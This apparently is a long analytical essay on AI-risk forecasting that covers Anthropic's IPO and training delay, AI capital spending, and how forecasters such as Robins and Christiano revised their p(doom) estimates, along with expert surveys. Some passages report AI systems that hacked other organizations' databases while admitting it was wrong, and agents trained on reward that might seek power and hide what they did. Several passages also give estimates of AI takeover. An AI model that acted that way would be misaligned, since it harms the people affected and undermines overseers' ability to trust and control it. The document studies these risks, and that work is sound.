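Anthropic is the best-documented case because it had to describe its risks to investors before it went public on November 19. It warned them that safety measures might slow it down relative to competitors and reduce its revenue growth, and that its directors' duty to the public might conflict with shareholders' interests. It also disclosed that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to better protect the model against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

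Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that training of the next model would be delayed by at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its safety work by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Both announcements may describe the same delay, so a forecaster should not count it twice. Even so, a newly public company gave up time it could have used to get ahead.

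Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. This is evidence that investors don't punish every delay, but only weak evidence that they reward caution. Some buyers may have been responding to weekend rumors that Anthropic's AI had found ways to break encryption, or to Amodei's request for laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals.

Amodei proposes that companies all wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try only 14 days on its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had explained why in September: a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage." Amodei also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders cannot easily check that, because they don't know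 what the company would otherwise have earned.

The claim that financial pressure makes AI companies careless is mostly an inference from their incentives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls a race for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes" and points out that the company asking for a slower race was winning it. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that slowing down may suit the companies, because a race costing billions may not be the best way to attract investors. If so, shareholders might welcome a slower race. But their aim would be to save money, which a company can do by cutting safety work as easily as by cutting training.

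The same uncertainty applies to lobbying. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large AI developers apply from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the level it supported for California's law. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because it trains its models more efficiently. He also said that the higher threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. A company that lobbied only to protect its profits would be expected to oppose such a change. But this is one company's public position, taken while it could easily raise money. Lobbyists can support a rule in public and weaken its details in private, and a company with falling revenue would have more reason to do so.

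### Conditions in late 2026

Bank analysts expected capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta to reach about $860 billion in 2026 and nearly $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to 中财网's *AI支出暴增拖累科技巨头自由现金流 2026年或转负* (2026), a Chinese financial report from August. The 2026 estimate was probably too high, because by October the companies' own plans totaled at most about $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*.

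Even the lower figure is more than these companies can comfortably afford. Free cash flow is the money a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. The analysts expected the four companies' combined free cash flow to fall from $180 billion in 2025 to minus $64 billion in 2026 and minus $144 billion in 2027. Reuters' *Alphabet’s cash burn raises alarm for Big Tech as AI spending climbs* (2026) reports that Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the second quarter, for the first time on record. Meta's was negative in the third. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that by the end of October, the five biggest technology companies were spending more on AI than their operations brought in.

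None of the four companies is about to run out of money. Meta has over $82 billion in cash and securities, and is creating a class of shares that it can sell without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026) found that the investments were starting to pay off. Customers have promised the four companies about $2.3 trillion in future business, but some of those customers are probably AI companies that also depend on investors. Anthropic alone has committed to spending $900.9 billion on infrastructure, but its revenue over nine months was $33.2 billion. If investors lost faith in the AI companies, their promises could lose value just when the four companies needed them.

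Anthropic's offering raised a record $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). This would pay for two years of computing at the third quarter's rate, or about one year if spending kept quadrupling. The company raised the money during a sharp fall in technology shares. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% on November 5 and stood about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

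The likely effects below are inferences from these figures.

| Condition | Arrival date | Safeguards | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| High capital spending | Earlier | Less time, though more chips for safety research | More jobs and investments for politicians to protect |
| Negative free cash flow | No change while investors keep paying, later if they stop | Weaker, because delays become harder to afford | More pressure for light rules or public money |
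| Anthropic's offering | Slightly earlier | Uncertain: more money for safety, but shareholders to satisfy | More money for lobbying, by a company that has asked for stricter rules |
| Autumn fall in shares | Slightly later if it lasts | Slightly weaker if budgets shrink | Uncertain: less influence for the industry, but more sympathy |

The falls in share prices have probably not changed the timetable so far. Meta raised the low end of its planned spending for 2026 just before its shares dropped 7%, and Anthropic found plenty of buyers two weeks after the worst day for the Nasdaq.

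### If the boom ended in a crash

If AI shares lost most of their value in 2027 and lenders refused to finance new data centers, advanced AI would probably arrive later. But companies would still have the chips they had already bought, and if customers also cut their spending, some of those chips would become available for research. Surviving companies could also buy bankrupt rivals' equipment cheaply. The delay might therefore be shorter than one would expect from the fall in investment, and there might be no delay if AI were already automating its own research.

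Safety could suffer in the meantime. A company that expects to run out of cash in six months has little to lose by releasing a model it has doubts about early. Pausing training would also cost more than it does now. When demand is strong, a company that pauses can sell the spare capacity to customers, but in a crash it would keep paying for idle chips. Companies might also dismiss safety staff, whose work brings in little revenue. The forecaster Nathan Young thinks that spreading revenue across many companies lowers the risk. If he is right, a crash that left only one or two survivors would increase the risk.

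Politicians could respond by tightening the rules or by loosening them. A poorer industry would have less to spend on lobbying, and voters who had lost their savings might want to punish it. But a government afraid of recession, or of losing to China, might relax the rules to help companies recover. A rescue could also increase the government's control. The United States took a majority stake in General Motors when it rescued the company in 2009, and a government with a similar stake in an AI company could order it to slow down or speed up.

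Clara can use her four situations to compare these possibilities. Suppose that after the bad news about monitoring and alignment, she puts the chance of safety if AI arrives early at 42% with weak politics and 75% with strong politics. If AI arrives late, she puts it at 66% with weak politics and 87% with strong. She still thinks early arrival is 60% likely, but that estimate falls to 45% in every version of the crash below.

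| What happens | Strong politics if early | Strong politics if late | Chance of safety overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | 30% | 50% | 61.7% |
| The crash only delays AI | 30% | 50% | 65.4% |
| It also weakens industry lobbying | 40% | 60% | 68.1% |
| It delays AI, but politicians protect the industry | 20% | 30% | 61.6% |
| It delays AI, but cuts to safety take 5 points off every situation | 30% | 50% | 60.4% |
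| It delays AI, with both protection and cuts | 20% | 30% | 56.6% |

The delay alone raises Clara's estimate of the chance of a safe outcome by 3.7 points. A modest swing towards protecting the industry would cancel that gain, and so would safety cuts that lowered her estimate by more than 3.7 points in every situation. Her estimates of these effects are uncertain by much more than 3.7 points, so she cannot tell in advance whether a crash would make a safe outcome more or less likely.

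Research compute at the leading companies would be the most useful figure for narrowing down the delay, since capital spending also includes chips that serve customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power, and the audited disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose would let outsiders compare companies before and after a crash. To judge the effect on safety, outsiders could check whether the companies with the biggest losses also cut the largest share of their safety staff and computing power, or stop delaying models that worry them. Anthropic's decision in January will be a small early test, especially if its shares are falling and a rival has just released a stronger model. On politics, the terms of any rescue would be more informative than speeches about it. Clara's estimate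 would rise if public money came with inspections and limits on research, and fall if it came with weaker state laws.

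## Forecasters who changed their estimates, and their reasons

Clara is invented, so we know exactly how much each of her reasons changed her estimate. Real forecasters usually publish a new number and some reasons, but not how much each reason contributed. Liam Robins is an exception. He was a mathematics student at George Washington University when he first published his p(doom) in June 2025. His update a year later, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026), gives the old and new probability of every step, so anyone can redo the calculation.

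### From 3% to 17.42%

Robins used a list of eleven claims from the podcaster Liron Shapira, who thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone within our lifetimes. Each claim is a reason to expect that it won't. Shapira calls the list the Doom Train, and anyone who accepts a claim gets off at that stop. In the table, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that outperforms people at all significant mental work, and superalignment means aligning a superintelligence. The last column shows how much Robins's probability of doom, before any discount, would have changed if he had changed only that claim.

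| Claim | June 2025 | August 2026 | Effect on doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI isn't coming soon (by 2040) | 15% | 5% | +4.4 points |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% | None |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% | None |
| 4. Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% | +4.4 points |
| 5 and 6. Development is safe and progress manageable, which Robins merges into "people will stop a misaligned AGI in time" | 20% | 30% | −3.5 points |
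| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 25% | 25% | None |
| 8. Superalignment is a tractable problem | 20% | 20% | None |
| 9. After superalignment, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% | None |
| 10. A misaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% | None |
| 11. Predicting AI doom is bad reasoning | No number | No number | None |

Humanity is safe if claim 1 or 2 is true. If claim 3, 4, 7 or 8 is true, the AI is harmless or aligned, and the chance that things then go well is 80% (claim 9). If claims 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8 are all false, people may still stop the AI, or it may spare them. With the August probabilities, a misaligned AI that nobody stops accounts for 32.9 percentage points of Robins's probability of doom. Another 9.3 points, more than a fifth of the total, come from worlds where there is no AI takeover because the AI is harmless or aligned, but the future still goes badly.

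The total is 42.2%, up from 37.5% a year earlier. The rise of 4.7 points is smaller than the sum of the separate effects because the changes interact. A better chance of stopping a misaligned AI raises the total more when such an AI is more likely to exist.

Robins changed claim 1 after a year of better AI agents and breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. He thought a recession might slow progress, but only for a while. He became less hopeful about claim 4, partly because he had grown more doubtful that objective moral truths exist and partly because smarter AI systems were still doing things they admitted were wrong, such as hacking into other organizations' databases. But accidents like these during the year also made him more hopeful about claims 5 and 6, because they suggested that dangers would appear gradually and because companies and officials had started to pay attention.

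### How the discount changed

In 2025, Robins thought 37.5% was far too high. He multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was tiny, and by 0.6 because AI developers and top officials did not seem alarmed. Together these reduced the estimate to 3.38%.

His article originally gave an estimate of 2.76%, or 30.6% before the discount, with claim 7 at 50%. He then read Anthropic's paper on agentic misalignment, decided that AI was much less likely to be aligned by default, and cut claim 7 to 25%, which raised the estimate to 3.38%. This small increase was the only change that came entirely from new technical evidence. He described it to Shapira in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*.

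In 2026 he dropped two of the three factors and replaced the one for superforecasters with a weighted average. Their median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, and he gave it a weight of 60%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Multiplying by 0.2, as he had before, is the same as giving 80% weight to someone who thinks the risk is zero. The whole revision therefore divides into five steps.

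| Change, in this order | Estimate afterwards | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.4% | |
| Drop the discount for failed predictions of doom | 4.5% | 1.1 |
| Drop the discount for calm insiders | 7.5% | 3.0 |
| Put superforecasters at 0.88% instead of zero | 8.2% | 0.7 |
| Cut their weight from 80% to 60% | 15.5% | 7.3 |
| Update the claims | 17.4% | 1.9 |

If Robins had updated the claims first, they would have added only 0.4 points, because the old discount would have shrunk their effect. His new views about AI itself therefore account for between 0.4 and 1.9 of the 14 points. Robins also says that most of the increase came from changing his model.

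Over half of the rise comes from trusting superforecasters less. One of Robins's reasons is that they had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did reach. But he admits that the 60% weight he gives them is largely arbitrary. A weight of 70% would have produced an estimate of 13.3%, and 50% would have produced 21.6%. He also mentions that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same 60% weight gives 4.9%. A forecaster who saw the same events and agreed with him on all eleven claims could therefore have reported almost no change by combining the estimates differently.

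The average also combines estimates of two different outcomes. The superforecasters estimated the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, while Robins's "doom" seems to include bad futures in which most people live.

Robins's reasons for dropping the other two discounts are good but incomplete. He argues that nobody could have survived to record an earlier human extinction, so the lack of one proves nothing. That is true of extinction, but many failed prophecies were about famines or the collapse of civilization, which survivors would have noticed. Keeping the old factor of 0.75 would have lowered his final estimate to 13%. He also now thinks insiders can see a danger and carry on anyway, because of competition or because they think the benefits are worth it. But if an alarm from insiders would be evidence of danger, their silence must have been at least weak evidence of safety.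 By the time he wrote, over 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed the letter on pacing development. He gives neither the silence nor the alarm any weight, which may make his new estimate slightly too low.

Robins had already made the largest change in the table during the 2025 debate. Shapira read out warnings from former national security officials and questioned each discount, and Robins weakened all three and arrived at 8%. His new factor for superforecasters was 0.4, equivalent to the 60% weight that he adopted in August 2026. In his 2026 article, Robins measures the rise from 3.38%, but his estimate roughly doubled from the 8% he gave in the debate.

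Robins told Shapira that his 95% range ran from about 0.1% to 80% or 90%, so 3.38% and 17.42% are both well within it.

### Christiano's near-term warning

In *My views on “doom”*, Christiano (2023) put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, without setting a deadline. On September 9, 2026, he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within the next year and 15% within the next three years.

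Christiano gives the same 15% as in 2023, but for a much shorter period. The earlier figure covered every year in which humans might build such systems, and the new one covers three years. Christiano also writes "I now believe" that the risk is near, so this is a revision.

Christiano's total has probably risen too, though this is less certain because the statement doesn't include one. In 2023 he put the chance of takeover of either kind at 22%. If that still held, 15 of those points would fall before the autumn of 2029, leaving only 7 for any time after that. But he thinks fully automating AI research could easily take several years, in which case a lot of the danger would come later.

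Christiano's reasons are mostly about dates and technical evidence. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate its research within 18 months. Christiano thinks the six months after that could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Developers also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He had long considered this possible, and the accidents of 2026 persuaded him that the risk was more than theoretical. On politics, he believes that an acceptable level of risk would require coordination within and between countries, and that the industry is not on track for it.

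Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says the researcher had long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. This makes his warning more striking than one from a lifelong pessimist, though he had never thought the risk was small.

In November he told Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, treated this as an estimate of about 10%, two and a half times the 4% he had given in September. His words allow for a much smaller change, because the midpoint between 1% and 10% in terms of ratios is about 3%, so even 4% is more like 10% than 1%.

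He probably did become more worried, because he had new reasons. Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, and to METR's finding about Anthropic. But he might only have moved risk from 2028 or 2029 into the coming year, without raising his estimate of the total.

The November figures also suggest a high risk of takeover if superintelligence arrives. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence at one in three. If takeover requires superintelligence and has a 10% probability over the year, the risk once superintelligence arrives is at least 30%. That is double the 15% estimate from 2023, which already assumed that people would try to prevent a takeover.

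Christiano considers such an early arrival dangerous partly because AI developers' security is poor. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. If a company paused for safety, a rival might steal its methods and race ahead. Christiano thinks fixing this would take at least several months and possibly a year, so he wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have done it. He admits that few people share this view.

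### Hubinger's 10%

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% came in the same week but is much harder to call a revision. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) adds the condition "without proper safeguards". The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omits both the condition and the ten-year limit.

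The condition would matter a lot if Hubinger meant it as part of the estimate. For example, if there were an even chance that companies would adopt proper safeguards, and these cut the risk from 10% to 2%, the overall risk would be 6%.

In his 2025 essay, Hubinger was already much more worried about future models than current ones, and the September post attaches a percentage to the same view. Without an earlier percentage for the same event and period, nobody can say whether his estimate rose, fell or stayed the same. The post looks more like a restatement of his view than a change in it, though it suddenly reached a huge audience.

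Hinton also restated an earlier view that week. He told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor reported, and his own range was already 10–20%. Of the three famous researchers who raised the alarm within those two days, only Christiano had clearly changed his mind.

### Have we already lost?

Some people revise their outlook without giving a number. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts from early 2026, asks whether the AI safety community has passed a point of no return, after which doom is likely and effectively outside its control. The author answers no, but is more pessimistic than in 2024. The reasons for greater pessimism are these:

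- **Company commitments have weakened.** The author helped to write the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to stop development if tests reveal dangerous abilities. Most companies adopted weaker versions, and many of these don't mention withdrawing a model at all. Anthropic, which pioneered the policies, has loosened its own.
- **Progress has been fast.** Nearly full automation of coding by 2028 is now a serious possibility, and plans that needed more time are in trouble.
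- **Ambitious research has disappointed.** Several programs that aimed to solve large parts of alignment rigorously, including one at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, have not produced a major success.
- **Talent is concentrated at Anthropic.** It now employs most of the field's talent, so its mistakes and its financial motives affect nearly everyone's work.
- **The US administration is hostile.** It has revoked earlier measures, antagonized allies whose cooperation might be needed, and openly opposed "AI safety".

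The reasons for hope in *Have we already lost?* are partly old and partly new:

- **The risks have become concrete.** Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of what it could do to insecure software, and people reason better about a danger like that than about an abstract argument.
- **The American public is skeptical of AI.** Its main complaints are electricity use and lost jobs, but voters in both parties seem to want dangerous development slowed.
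- **Safety institutions have survived.** Most government institutes and company safety teams from 2024 still exist, and many have grown.
- **Anthropic has kept up with its rivals.** In 2024 many people doubted that it could, which made any plan that relied on a cautious leading company look weak.
- **Practical methods have kept working.** Models were still bad at acting covertly, their written reasoning remained fairly honest, and none had deliberately sabotaged a company's work.

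Counting the reasons for raising and lowering estimates would be misleading, because some developments do both. Fast progress leaves less time but also makes the risks concrete. Anthropic's success puts a cautious company near the front of AI development but draws researchers away from everywhere else. One reader called the claim about researchers an exaggeration, since many safety organizations are independent of Anthropic. Another thought it plausible for technical research but false for policy and public opinion.

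Some of these reasons also became outdated quickly. The Hugging Face incident and AISI's December findings on monitoring weaken the claim that safety methods keep working, which was the strongest technical reason for hope. However, the federal order against Claude makes the administration's hostility to AI safety a less reliable predictor of its actions.

The question in *Have we already lost?* is narrower than p(doom). A reader objected that other people might still be able to steer events after the AI safety community had lost its influence. The author could therefore have answered yes and still given a fairly low probability of doom, or answered no and given a high one.

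### A fall from 5% to 1%

In 2025, the forecaster Nathan Young lowered his p(doom) from 5% to 1% after listing a number of risks that had changed, according to a comment on *My AI vibes are shifting*. Some of his reasons were political. He agreed that China did not seem to want to race or to put AI in charge of key processes, though he thought this made the situation less bad than it might have been rather than good. He also suspected that he had counted geopolitical instability twice, and he noted that revenue was spread across many companies.

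The commenter could not see why these considerations should justify a fall from 5% to 1%. The question is fair, because that fall divides the odds of doom by 5.2. To justify it, the evidence as a whole would have to be about five times as likely in a world that avoids doom as in one that doesn't. Robins's rise from 3.38% to 17.42% multiplies the odds by 6. The two men made changes of similar size in opposite directions, and in both cases the new facts they listed seem too weak to explain the change.

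Other people move from dismissing the danger to taking it seriously without giving a percentage. In the 2025 debate with Shapira, Robins recalled that the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had recently become convinced that AI doom was plausible. This did not persuade Robins, who cared only about the views of superforecasters and people with inside information. Patel's change of mind in November 2026 was about when AI would match the best experts, and not necessarily about the risk.

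### What the revisions have in common

The reasons people gave can be sorted by type. Hubinger and Hinton are not in the table because neither clearly revised an estimate.

| | Dates | Politics | Money | Technical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robins, more worried | AGI by 2040 more likely | Companies and officials now respond to accidents, which lowered his estimate | A recession would only slow AI for a while | AI systems do things they admit are wrong |
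| Christiano, more worried | Superintelligence possible within a year | Little coordination, and security too weak to allow a safe pause | None | Alignment still difficult, and accidents that fit an old theory |
| *Have we already lost?*, more worried | Coding could be automated by 2028 | Weak commitments and a hostile administration, but a skeptical public | Anthropic's commercial success helps and hurts | Ambitious research disappointed, but practical methods held up |
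| Young, less worried | None | China less eager to race | Revenue spread over many companies | None |

Every forecaster who revised upward cited faster progress. Forecasters cited political news for revisions in both directions, and sometimes the same person cited it for both. Investment was a minor reason throughout, even though these revisions came during an investment boom, perhaps because forecasters see it as a cause of faster progress and already account for it in their timelines.

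The largest changes often have little to do with the news. Robins decided to trust other people less, and Greenblatt's estimate for Plan A seems to have risen because he began to assume imperfect governments. Such corrections can be improvements, but they reflect problems with the earlier estimate more than events of the past year. Counting all 14 points of Robins's change as evidence that the world became more dangerous would overstate Robins's own reading of events at least about sevenfold.

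The upward revisions are not independent either, because Robins and Christiano both cite AI's results in mathematics and the accidents at AI companies. If those accidents turn out to have an innocent explanation, both estimates should fall.

People who publish a change of mind are also an unusual group, since few people write an article to say that their estimate hasn't changed. Shapira runs a podcast of debates about p(doom). When Robins offered to lower one of his probabilities, Shapira said it was probably the first time in the show's first year that anyone had agreed to a significant change. People who stop worrying may also lose interest and stop writing about the subject.

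Published changes of mind can suggest a trend where there is none. Suppose that in one year, 100 of 1,000 forecasters become much more worried, 100 become much less worried, and the rest stay about the same. If 20% of the newly worried write about it but only 5% of the newly reassured do, readers will find 20 forecasters who became more worried and 5 who became less worried, even though the group's average may not have changed. The only way to avoid this is to choose the forecasters in advance and ask all of them again later, including those with nothing new to say.

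## What expert surveys and forecasting panels show

Repeated surveys can show whether a whole group has changed its mind, including the people who never publish an estimate.

### Surveys of AI researchers since 1972

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. One question asked about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered it thought the risk was negligible, and most of the others thought it was substantial (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

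Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of people in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people, and 170 replied (31%). They asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040, and the mean was 2081 because a few people chose dates centuries away. Respondents then assumed that such AI would exist at some point and divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity. On average, they gave 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" and 13% to "on balance bad".

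The 18% depends heavily on who replied. Of the people who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence, 65% answered, and they put the chance of catastrophe at 24%. Only 10% of a Greek association of AI researchers answered, and they put it at 6%. The most-cited AI authors put it at 8%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited instead of the number who replied would give an average of about 12%.

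In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to about 20,000 authors and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. They offered payment and mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to respond.

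Every respondent gave a probability that the long-run result of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median was 5%, as in 2016 and 2022. Each respondent also received one of three similar questions, chosen at random:

- the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" (median 5%, mean 16.2%)
- the chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same thing (median 10%)
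- the chance that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years (median 5%)

The mean is three times the median for the first question because a minority gave very high answers. The 10% median for the question about losing control of AI is odder, because it is twice the median for the first question. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could ruin humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent. But the groups were random, so the gap probably arose because mentioning a loss of control brought a particular disaster to mind.

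### The dates moved but the risk did not

In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as machines outperforming humans at every task. The median for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116, according to Sarma and colleagues. The medians on the three risk questions that appeared in both surveys stayed at 5%, 5% and 10%.

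This is weak evidence that researchers see no connection between when AI arrives and how dangerous it is. None of those three questions has a deadline, so an earlier date matters only if the respondent thinks early arrival is more dangerous. Suppose a researcher does think so, putting the risk at 8% if AI arrives before 2050 and 3% if it arrives later, and raises the chance of early arrival from 40% to 55%. The overall risk rises from 5% to 5.75%, and the researcher will probably still write 5%.

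The 2023 survey also drew on six venues instead of two, so the two groups were not quite comparable. Still, the steady medians count against a very strong link between timelines and risk. If most researchers thought that shortening timelines by 13 years doubled the risk, the medians should have risen.

The fourth survey, which ran in December 2024, may have found an increase. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a page that collects estimates of AI risk, reports that 1,580 researchers took part and that their median estimate of the risk was 10%, double the 2023 figure, on a question with no date. But the median for one undated question, about losing control, was already 10% in 2022 and 2023, so the estimate has doubled only if the new figure comes from a different undated question.

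Even a real doubling of the median might reflect very little change. People like round numbers, so many answer 5% or 10% and few choose anything in between. Suppose 51% of researchers answer 5% or less and the rest answer 10% or more. If one researcher in fifty switches from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, while the mean rises by 0.1 percentage points.

Researchers' views on policy may be easier to interpret than their risk estimates. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could hold that view whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 50%.

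### What AI safety leaders think

In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential security surveyed the leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety they had invited. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Half of them expected that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

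The 25% is five times the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but the two questions differ. The summit's question did not mention AI, so a nuclear war that permanently ended civilization would count. It also did not define "disempowerment". One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% and the chance of permanent disempowerment much higher, and added that a disempowered humanity might still have a good future.

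People at the summit who expected AI sooner tended to see slightly more risk. The correlation was −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. Expected dates had a clearer effect on priorities. Those who expected AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

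On governance, 73% of respondents wanted more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power. They put advocacy and policy at the top of the fields that most needed extra resources, and technical safety research tenth of fourteen. This fits the view that political will is now scarcer than research ideas, though the question was about where more money would help, not which field matters most.

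The organizers had invited people who already worked on these dangers, so a high median was almost guaranteed. One reader also complained that attendees had received essays in which well-known figures argued for some of the priorities the attendees then endorsed. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays.

### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions AI experts, 60 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions), and about 1,400 members of the public. Returning to the same people avoids the problem AI Impacts had when it changed its list of venues. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the eighth wave was the first to repeat an earlier question, which was about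 AI's effect on society by 2040.

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, came closest to measuring how the pace of AI progress changes the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work.

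| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These experts associate faster AI progress with about five times the risk over the century. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed so many people.

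Someone who shares the panel's views can use these figures to calculate how much a change of timeline should affect their estimate of the risk. If they consider only these two scenarios and raise the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40%, their estimate of the risk by 2100 rises from 3.6% to 5.2%. This is an increase of about 44%, but only 1.6 percentage points.

The comparison is hard to interpret because the slow scenario stops at 2030, and superintelligence could still arrive later, such as in 2045. The 2% might mean that the experts think a late arrival is much safer, or that they doubt superintelligence will arrive this century. Only the first view would be a reason to delay AI and then build it.

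In LEAP, experts and superforecasters also both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The federal order against Claude came two days after the survey closed and did not count, because the models had already been released. The order is surely about as informative about political will as a restriction on a first release would be, so the 50% understates the chance of a government acting against a model in some way.

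If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies turn authoritarian by 2040. The tenth wave covered possible gains from rapid progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions a ten-year jump in life expectancy among them.

The panel has probably underestimated the pace of AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Assuming the same chance each year, that is about 6% a year, and AI did it in 2026. One surprise does not discredit the panel, but by its own figures, an expert who now thinks rapid progress is more likely should also expect more risk.

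Murphy and colleagues also found that only about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, and a median doesn't show either.

### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested what happens when forecasters have months to argue and a reason to reconsider, which surveys don't give them. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar and the institute. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast well.

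The median superforecaster's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the median AI expert's was 3%. Neither group had changed the other's estimates much. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director discusses why the superforecasters' estimates were so much lower.

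The experts and superforecasters may have disagreed at first because different kinds of people joined each group. About 42% of the experts had been to meetups of effective altruists, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who agree to spend months forecasting existential risks may also be more worried than those who decline. These differences would explain the initial gap but not why it lasted.

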